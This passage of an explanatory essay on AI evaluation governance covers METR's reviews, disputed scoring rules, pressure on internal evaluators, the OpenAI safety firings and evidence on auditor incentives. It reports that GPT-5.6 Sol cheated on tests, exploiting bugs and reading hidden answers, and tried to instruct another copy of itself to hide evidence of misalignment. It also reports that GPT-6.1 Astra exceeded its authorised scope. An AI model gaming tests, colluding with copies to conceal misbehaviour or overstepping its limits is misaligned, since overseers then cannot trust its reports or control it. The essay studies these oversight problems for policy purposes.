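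This outside evidence reasonably supports a judgement made in May, but Anthropic had to decide in February, before those months of public use. The absence of public reports is also better evidence about what customers do with a model than about what happens inside AI companies, where automated AI research would probably begin. On METR's account, Anthropic reached a correct conclusion in its report but did not publish adequate grounds for it.

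METR's grading scale partly hides this. An issue is graded critical only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion, so a badly supported argument can avoid the lowest grade if there is strong evidence from elsewhere. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. In its October 2025 review, by contrast, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on sabotage risk and found the published evidence rigorous enough to support it. A reader who looks only at whether METR agreed would see no difference between the two reviews.

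METR found one factual problem in Anthropic's risk report, which said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five people it contacted never directly said so, and "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

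METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it produced two versions of its review. It wrote the updated version as if the correction had been made, and in that version it finds no problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. The original version counts the error as a significant issue, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let METR publish the criticism without redactions.

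### The survey of the next model

Anthropic repeated the survey, with 18 people, for a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. This time, Anthropic didn't follow up with them, though it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

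If these were five different people, they made up 28% of respondents, compared with 31% in the first answers about Opus 4.6. Someone comparing the published results would instead see a rise from 0% to 28%, most or all of which could come from the missing follow-up. The samples are too small to show that opinion changed, and the questions may also have differed too much.

By then, Anthropic's policy had a different threshold. A model would reach it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey about entry-level staff was now only indirect evidence. Mythos Preview also passed the cut-offs on all but one of the automated research tests, and Anthropic no longer used them to decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

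The rule-out rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The company called this judgement informed but admitted that its basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible. It published examples of the model's failures, including one in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky speed measurement. These examples show that the model has weaknesses a good researcher would not have, but not how often they appear, because Anthropic selected them as illustrations.

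Outsiders have also found Anthropic's staff surveys hard to examine. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that there was virtually no public information about how Anthropic had conducted a staff survey on productivity.

The judgement became harder as Anthropic's staff used AI more. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI, so a judgement close to the twofold mark depends on an estimate.

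### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at its release in mid-2026, depended almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, though it may finish much faster.

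METR estimates the horizon by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Estimates far above a day are therefore extrapolated from shorter tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing an exploit that revealed information about the hidden tests.

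METR calculated the horizon in three ways, each treating these attempts differently. The last two columns show what would happen if an invented policy required stronger safeguards above 50 hours or above 100 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Cut-off of 50 hours | Cut-off of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
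| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Safeguards required | No new safeguards |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense when the aim is to measure how well a model does the intended work, since a model that reads a hidden answer hasn't shown that it could have worked it out. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

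When evaluators are trying to rule out a dangerous capability, scoring a shortcut as a failure favours the developer, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. If the threshold concerns cyberattacks, however, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test might be the ability the evaluators are looking for.

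Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length. The interval for this estimate runs from under two working days to more than five working years, so it doesn't show whether the model is above or below either cut-off. Anthropic nevertheless discards trials with such problems from its own automated research tests, including those in which Mythos Preview cheated. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores for the same model behaviour, each following an ordinary convention.

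The wording of the test may also affect the score. METR believes that the instructions and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. A clearer rule against cheating might have led the same model to make more honest attempts and fewer disputed ones.

A policy based on time horizons would need to specify, before anyone saw the results, how to score cheating. It could also require the developer to calculate the horizon in several ways and apply the safeguards if any credible estimate exceeded the cut-off. That would make it harder for the developer to choose a favourable estimate, but some harmless models would trigger costly safeguards because they had found bugs in a test.

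METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The trend is the weaker reason, because pre-release tests are partly meant to catch the occasional model that departs from it.

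OpenAI needed a stronger finding than METR's. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after METR's evaluation, said that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for self-improvement. METR's conclusion does not confirm this, because a model can be above High and still well below Critical.

METR also drew a conclusion about the model's intentions from its bad behaviour. OpenAI had told METR about incidents during internal use, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested the company would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

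The argument is plausible, but it leaves open whether a model with a clean test result behaves well or hides bad behaviour well. Catching clumsy concealment is also weak evidence that an evaluator would catch skilled concealment. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

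## Internal evaluators' authority and the pressure on them

Evaluators inside a developer can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but someone else decides what happens next. At OpenAI and Anthropic, evaluators advise and senior executives decide. How much their advice influences the decision depends on the formal rules and on the consequences for employees who give unwelcome advice.

### Who can overrule whom

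OpenAI describes its decision-making chain in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, which defines "Leadership" as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

| Who | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Settles whether the framework covers a model, can ask for more tests, recommends for or against release | Cannot block a release |
| Leadership | Makes every final decision, accepts any remaining risk, appoints the group's members and chair | The board may reverse a decision |
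| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions and demand reports from leadership | The power to reverse a decision belongs to the board |

Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI did not limit this clause to emergencies, when a company shouldn't have to wait for a committee to meet, and the framework already has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks. A chief executive could rely on the clause to approve a launch before the group had given its view, although the group is supposed to review every release the framework covers.

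Members of the group serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. A spokesperson described this to Obsolete as a balance between continuity and "fresh and timely perspectives" (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). A member who wants a second year therefore depends on the executives whose launches the group reviews.

The framework requires the group to "strive" to recommend steps that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable aim, but it means the group weighs the drawbacks of delay when it forms its safety advice, and leadership weighs them again when it decides whether to follow that advice.

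OpenAI promises to document the reports that the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so an employee could find out that leadership had released a model against the group's advice. The public probably couldn't, because the list of what OpenAI promises to publish for major releases includes the company's own reasoning for the decision but not the group's recommendation. The company may also redact or summarise what it publishes.

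The Frontier Governance Framework also commits OpenAI to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. An auditor with access to these files could compare the justification with the group's advice. The section on public reporting doesn't mention overrides either.

The board can reverse a decision only if it hears about the disagreement. OpenAI promises the board committee "visibility into processes", but the appendix does not require anyone to tell the committee, before a release, that leadership has rejected a recommendation.

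Even an informed board may find its power hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned after 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). The dispute was not about a particular model's test results, but it could still make directors hesitate to overrule a chief executive on a launch.

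Anthropic gives the central role to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with a trust that elects some of the directors. The directors could object, but the two executives did not need their approval. Under the new policy, the conclusion that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached a threshold rested on the officer's own judgement. One named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee with rotating members, but also easier to pressure.

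### What an unwelcome finding costs

Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy, under which a model that crossed certain thresholds could require the company to slow down while its competitors kept building. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure.

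The two halves of this testimony deserve different weight. Karnofsky was admitting a weakness in his own company, which companies seldom do. But he was also explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so he had a reason to stress how badly the old rule had worked. His assurance that the calls were reasonable is an insider's opinion about his colleagues' honesty. Outsiders cannot check it without the records of the close cases, such as the survey of 16 staff on Claude Opus 4.6.

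Evaluators can face this kind of pressure without anyone giving an order. Suppose an evaluator at Tarn, the invented company, thinks there is a one in five chance that Tarn-2 gives a novice substantial help with a weapon. If she reports that she can't rule it out, 200 colleagues may lose three weeks of work each, and she will see many of them at work. If she rules it out, there is a four in five chance that she is right and everyone is pleased. If she is wrong, the harm falls on strangers, perhaps years later, and people may never trace it to her verdict.

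Real evaluators face the same imbalance. When OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August 2026, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, described the time needed to meet them as "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

Launch dates also have large commercial stakes. People familiar with OpenAI's finances said that its annual revenue had grown from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and that much of the growth came in the five weeks after it released GPT-5.6 (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026)). A delay of a few weeks during such growth could cost billions, particularly as Anthropic was reportedly growing faster.

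Employees who own shares have a personal stake in this. OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares and was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. A shareholder who sells in a buyback or after a listing keeps the gain from a quick launch and avoids any later loss. In principle, equity could make staff who keep their shares more careful, because a disaster would destroy its value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company.

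Executives can also weaken a safety team by giving it too little computing power, even if they never reject its advice. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been struggling for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Leike's team did research and did not approve releases, but evaluators also need computing power. With more of it, they can do more to draw out a model's capabilities. The current framework makes leadership responsible for providing the resources.

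Turnover at the top of the Preparedness team, which tracked and evaluated catastrophic risks, may have added to the problem. An evaluator with an unwelcome result needs a senior manager who will defend it, and a manager who is new to the job or about to leave is less able to do so. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry out of the head of preparedness role in July 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role after less than a year, saying he wanted to return to hands-on work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its senior staff to other groups. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that research leaders for each risk area all reported to its head of safety. None of these changes proves that anyone wanted weaker tests.

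A developer can reduce the pressure on internal evaluators by attaching milder consequences to a positive finding, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause. Evaluators may then be more candid, but their findings also restrain the company less. The developer can instead keep the consequences and protect the evaluators. This is harder, because the protection has to cover their pay, promotion and job security as well as their right to speak.

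### Costly findings that executives accepted

Internal evaluators sometimes deliver bad news and get a response. OpenAI issued its August warning about Astra only days after the evaluations behind it, and the warning delayed some of the company's own work. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion "last night".

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

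The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved, whereas the Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure what a model can do. A company looking for a way to release it could have argued that no new threshold was involved. But one claim OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are adequate is that a model "consistently understands and follows" instructions. A model that exceeds its authority undermines that claim, and executives used this basis in the policy to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back.

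How reassuring this is depends on the circumstances. OpenAI made the decision about two months after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident would have badly damaged its standing with customers, legislators and the public, so caution was also roughly in its commercial interest. A doubtful result on a model that nobody outside the company is worried about would be a harder test of the evaluators' authority. An outsider also can't tell from a shelved release whether evaluators changed the executives' minds or the executives already agreed with them.

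### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni had also helped investigate the breach, and was seeking support for an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable by people. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

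OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a public statement, its research leaders also alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

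Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni wrote that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

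Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information reported on a technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the logs of the breach. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to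 unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

By both OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts, the way employees communicated with an outside evaluator played some part in the firings. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. The company's spokeswoman said that it had not approved the use of Signal, and that this was not the "sole reason" for the firings, which implies that it was one reason.

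Whether anyone leaked anything remains in dispute. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source for the article. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes they mishandled. It may have legal or security reasons for this, but outsiders can't assess whether there was a breach without knowing what the information was.

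Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. He infers this from the timing and from the lack of a detailed explanation, and OpenAI rejects it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a genuine rule and enforce it more readily against critics. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who use Signal for work. There may be many of them, since Korbak said disappearing messages were regarded as a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley.

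The effect on other evaluators doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If OpenAI had explained exactly what the three did, the remaining staff could avoid doing it. Without that explanation, the safest course for an employee is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible, and so to withhold even things the company would have allowed them to share. Outside evaluators, even those with wide formal access, would then miss things that only an employee would think to mention.

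The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this request in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* and considers it a key early test of the company's intentions. Anthropic has shown that clear rules are possible by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model design, that it thinks carry a high risk of leaking.

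OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping a promise to bring in embedded evaluators. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, but they all consider the new terms weaker than what Altman had promised (Mowshowitz).

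### An internal auditor who reports to the board

If evaluators report to the executives whose launches they might delay, one remedy is an internal audit function, which checks a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would involve. Internal auditing dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. A chief audit executive runs the function and proposes a work plan for the board to approve. The staff may be employees, outside contractors or both.

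Internal auditors could work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect a model's real behaviour. At the system level, they would check things such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would examine who approves releases, how concerns reach senior staff, and what happens when someone overrides a safety decision.

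Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct source of evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date. They rate governance-level audits as cheap, stable and unlikely to delay technical work.

Governance seems the best place to start on the problems described here. An internal auditor at OpenAI could read every recommendation the Safety Advisory Group made in a year, compare it with what leadership did, and report each difference to the board. Most of the necessary documents should already exist, since OpenAI has promised to keep them. The auditor could also check whether the company investigated employees' concerns as its policy requires, and whether it disciplined critics the same way as other staff for the same conduct.

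Slowness is a serious limit of annual audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days, or about three a year. At that pace, an annual audit might not report a bad decision until the company had released two more models. More frequent reviews would help but would take more of the safety teams' time. An auditor could instead do a quick review whenever leadership rejected a recommendation. Such rejections should be rare enough to make this manageable.

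Expertise is as scarce in internal audit as it is among outside auditors. A conventional auditor may not notice that the group's reasons depended on a weak test. The people who would notice mostly work on the company's own safety teams or for outside evaluators. Hiring them into internal audit would provide the expertise but make the audit somewhat less independent, because they would be reviewing their friends and former managers. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive supported by outside specialists. This lets a company restrict its most sensitive information to its own staff, but the specialists may then miss the evidence they are best able to judge.

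An internal auditor's independence from the chief executive is also hard to secure in a company that its founders still run. Reporting to the board helps only if the board, not the chief executive, hires and fires the auditor and sets their pay. An auditor who holds shares in the company would still gain from a successful launch. Internal auditors also can't compel the directors to act. If the directors are told that leadership ignored a warning and choose to do nothing, the public will probably never hear of it, because internal audit reports normally stay inside the company.

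## Why an auditor may pass a client that should fail

An outside auditor does not depend on a company's chief executive for a salary, but it may depend on the company for its next contract. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from its own and can't see everything the agent does. A driver who knows nothing about engines, for example, has to trust a mechanic to say which repairs are necessary.

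An auditor who checks an AI developer is supposed to serve the public, which relies on the verdict. But the developer, not the public, can hire or dismiss the auditor. The developer also pays for the audit and decides how much evidence to show the auditor, and the public doesn't see that evidence.

### When a false pass pays

A false pass is a verdict that a client meets a requirement when it does not. A simple model with invented figures can illustrate when a self-interested auditor would give one.

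Suppose an auditor knows that its client should fail. If it says so, it loses business worth *V*. If it passes the client, there is a chance *q* that someone detects the false pass, which would cost the auditor *L* in fines, lost clients and damaged reputation. The auditor also bears its own cost of dishonesty, *h*, which covers things like guilt and the resignation of honest staff. The expected cost of the false pass is *qL* + *h*, so the auditor gives it when

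*V* > *qL* + *h*

Suppose Tarn's business is worth $2 million to its auditor, being caught giving a false pass would cost the auditor $20 million, and the auditor has no scruples, so *h* is zero. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected loss is $1 million and the auditor gains from the false pass. The break-even point is 10%, and at 15% the expected loss is $3 million, more than the business is worth. Scruples can make up for weak detection. An auditor whose own cost of dishonesty was $1.5 million would refuse even at 5%, because the total cost would be $2.5 million.

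*V* is usually more than the fee for one audit. It includes future audits, other services the auditor sells to the client, and work from other companies that would avoid an auditor known to be strict. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

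*L* can't exceed what the auditor is worth. If Tarn's auditor is a small firm worth $8 million, a 15% chance of detection means an expected loss of only $1.2 million, so the false pass is profitable after all. The loss may also come years later, when the people who signed the report have left the firm.

Unclear criteria lower *q*. To detect a false pass, someone has to review the verdict and show that it was wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a review. If Tarn's policy forbids releasing a model without a misuse filter if it scores above 70%, a reviewer might have a 75% chance of proving the false pass, which makes *q* 15%. If the policy depends on whether the model gives "substantial help", the auditor can reply that it read the term differently, and the chance of proof might be 25%. That lowers *q* to 5%, which is enough to make the false pass profitable. Unclear criteria may lower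 *h* too, since an auditor who can defend a verdict need not feel dishonest about it.

### Trying several evaluators

A developer can also get a false pass from honest evaluators. Suppose Tarn-2 is too dangerous to release, and each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If Tarn can try them all, it has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass.

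The public then learns much less from a pass. Suppose each evaluator would pass a safe model 90% of the time, and a reader initially thinks Tarn-2 is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If Tarn could use only one evaluator, a pass should raise the reader's confidence in the model's safety from 50% to 82%. If Tarn could try five and publish only a favourable result, a pass should raise it to only 60%, because nearly every safe model would get at least one pass, but so would two-thirds of unsafe models.

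The 67% figure assumes that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If all five used the same flawed test and always agreed, Tarn would gain nothing by asking more than one, and its chance of a pass would stay at 20%. Real evaluators are somewhere in between. Using a variety of methods helps find dangers that one method would miss, but it also gives a developer more verdicts to choose from. This problem mostly disappears if readers can see every evaluation the developer commissioned, including the unfavourable ones.

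Before any testing starts, a developer can also use evaluators' published reports to guess which ones would be strict, and choose a more lenient one. If developers did this for several years, lenient evaluators would get more work and some strict ones would close, so the average verdict would soften even if no evaluator changed its standards. Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

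### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Full audits of AI developers barely exist, so evidence about these incentives has to come from elsewhere. The best comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the regulator. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

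The regulator, the auditors and the factories nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The prices also suggested this. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would cost about $800. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

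The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
- Central payment: the auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings at the same places, typically about ten days later.
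- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges re-check some of these factories too, without warning the auditors. This let them compare auditors' reports with what was actually coming out of the factories under each system.

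| Measure | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that passed in audits but not in re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The true readings were widely spread, so the cluster of reported results just under the limit didn't come from factories cleaning up only as much as they had to. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

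The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the particle limit than the re-checks found.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms also reported more violations at factories in the reformed system than at those in the other system, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are closely involved with a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest form of that view, because the same firms became much more truthful when the terms of their work changed.

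Factories responded to the more truthful audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at factories in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

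The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings that met the standard rose only from 57% to about 60%, which could be due to chance. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern, since factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

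Random assignment and central payment brought *V* close to zero, because a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor or withhold its fee. The re-checks raised *q*. The accuracy bonus and the risk of being excluded from a well-paid scheme raised *L*.

The researchers tested these measures as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported under the reform jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, they could still win work through a reputation for leniency.

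The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of about $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if re-checkers began to collude with auditors. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes and supported this one, also credits local conditions. Gujarat's courts had a history of supervising polluters, and even factories and auditors broadly agreed that the old system had failed. An industry content with its auditors would probably resist such a reform more.

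### Bond ratings and car inspections

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied what happened when Standard and Poor's (S&P) stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and started charging the companies that issued the bonds. S&P switched in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. During those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

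During those four years, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain the rise, since it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bonds were of lower quality. This suggests that the rise reflected bias and was not just a correction of earlier ratings that were too harsh. An agency making such a correction would have had no reason to favour the issuers who paid most.

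Having the users of a verdict pay for it may not prevent a false pass, because users can want one too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against badly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy risky, profitable bonds while holding less capital. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports similar signs of bias towards investors' preferences, though less where the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. If a business that wanted to use a powerful AI model paid for the model's audit, it might likewise prefer an auditor who let the release go ahead.

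More competition among auditors may not help either. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests that 11,423 private stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed.

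The main reward for passing a car that should have failed was future repair work. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Servicing and repairs for one popular model cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of that was gross profit, so keeping a customer was worth far more than the test fee.

Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of their cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 once the researchers allowed for differences between the cars and neighbourhoods. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra rival turned roughly one failure in every hundred into a pass. The first rival had the largest effect, about three times the average.

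Areas with many testing stations differ in other ways from areas with few, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that the threat of losing customers caused the leniency. Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility company's vans, and have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.

They also found that rivals raised pass rates only when cheating was easy. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before all the computer's self-checks are ready again. New York let cars from model year 2000 or earlier take the test with two of these checks unready, but allowed newer cars only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. The slightly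 stricter rule seems to have removed most of the room to compete by being lenient.

Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate of stations in their first year by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established stations. New stations had few regular customers and little time to find them, since 40% closed within a year. To attract drivers, they could offer an easy test but not a low introductory price.

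Bennett and colleagues inferred this leniency from pass rates, not from catching individual stations cheating. They measured the effect of adding one competitor, which is much smaller than the full effect of letting drivers choose who tests their cars. Earlier studies they cite, which used an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass by fraud.

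### How far this applies to AI evaluators

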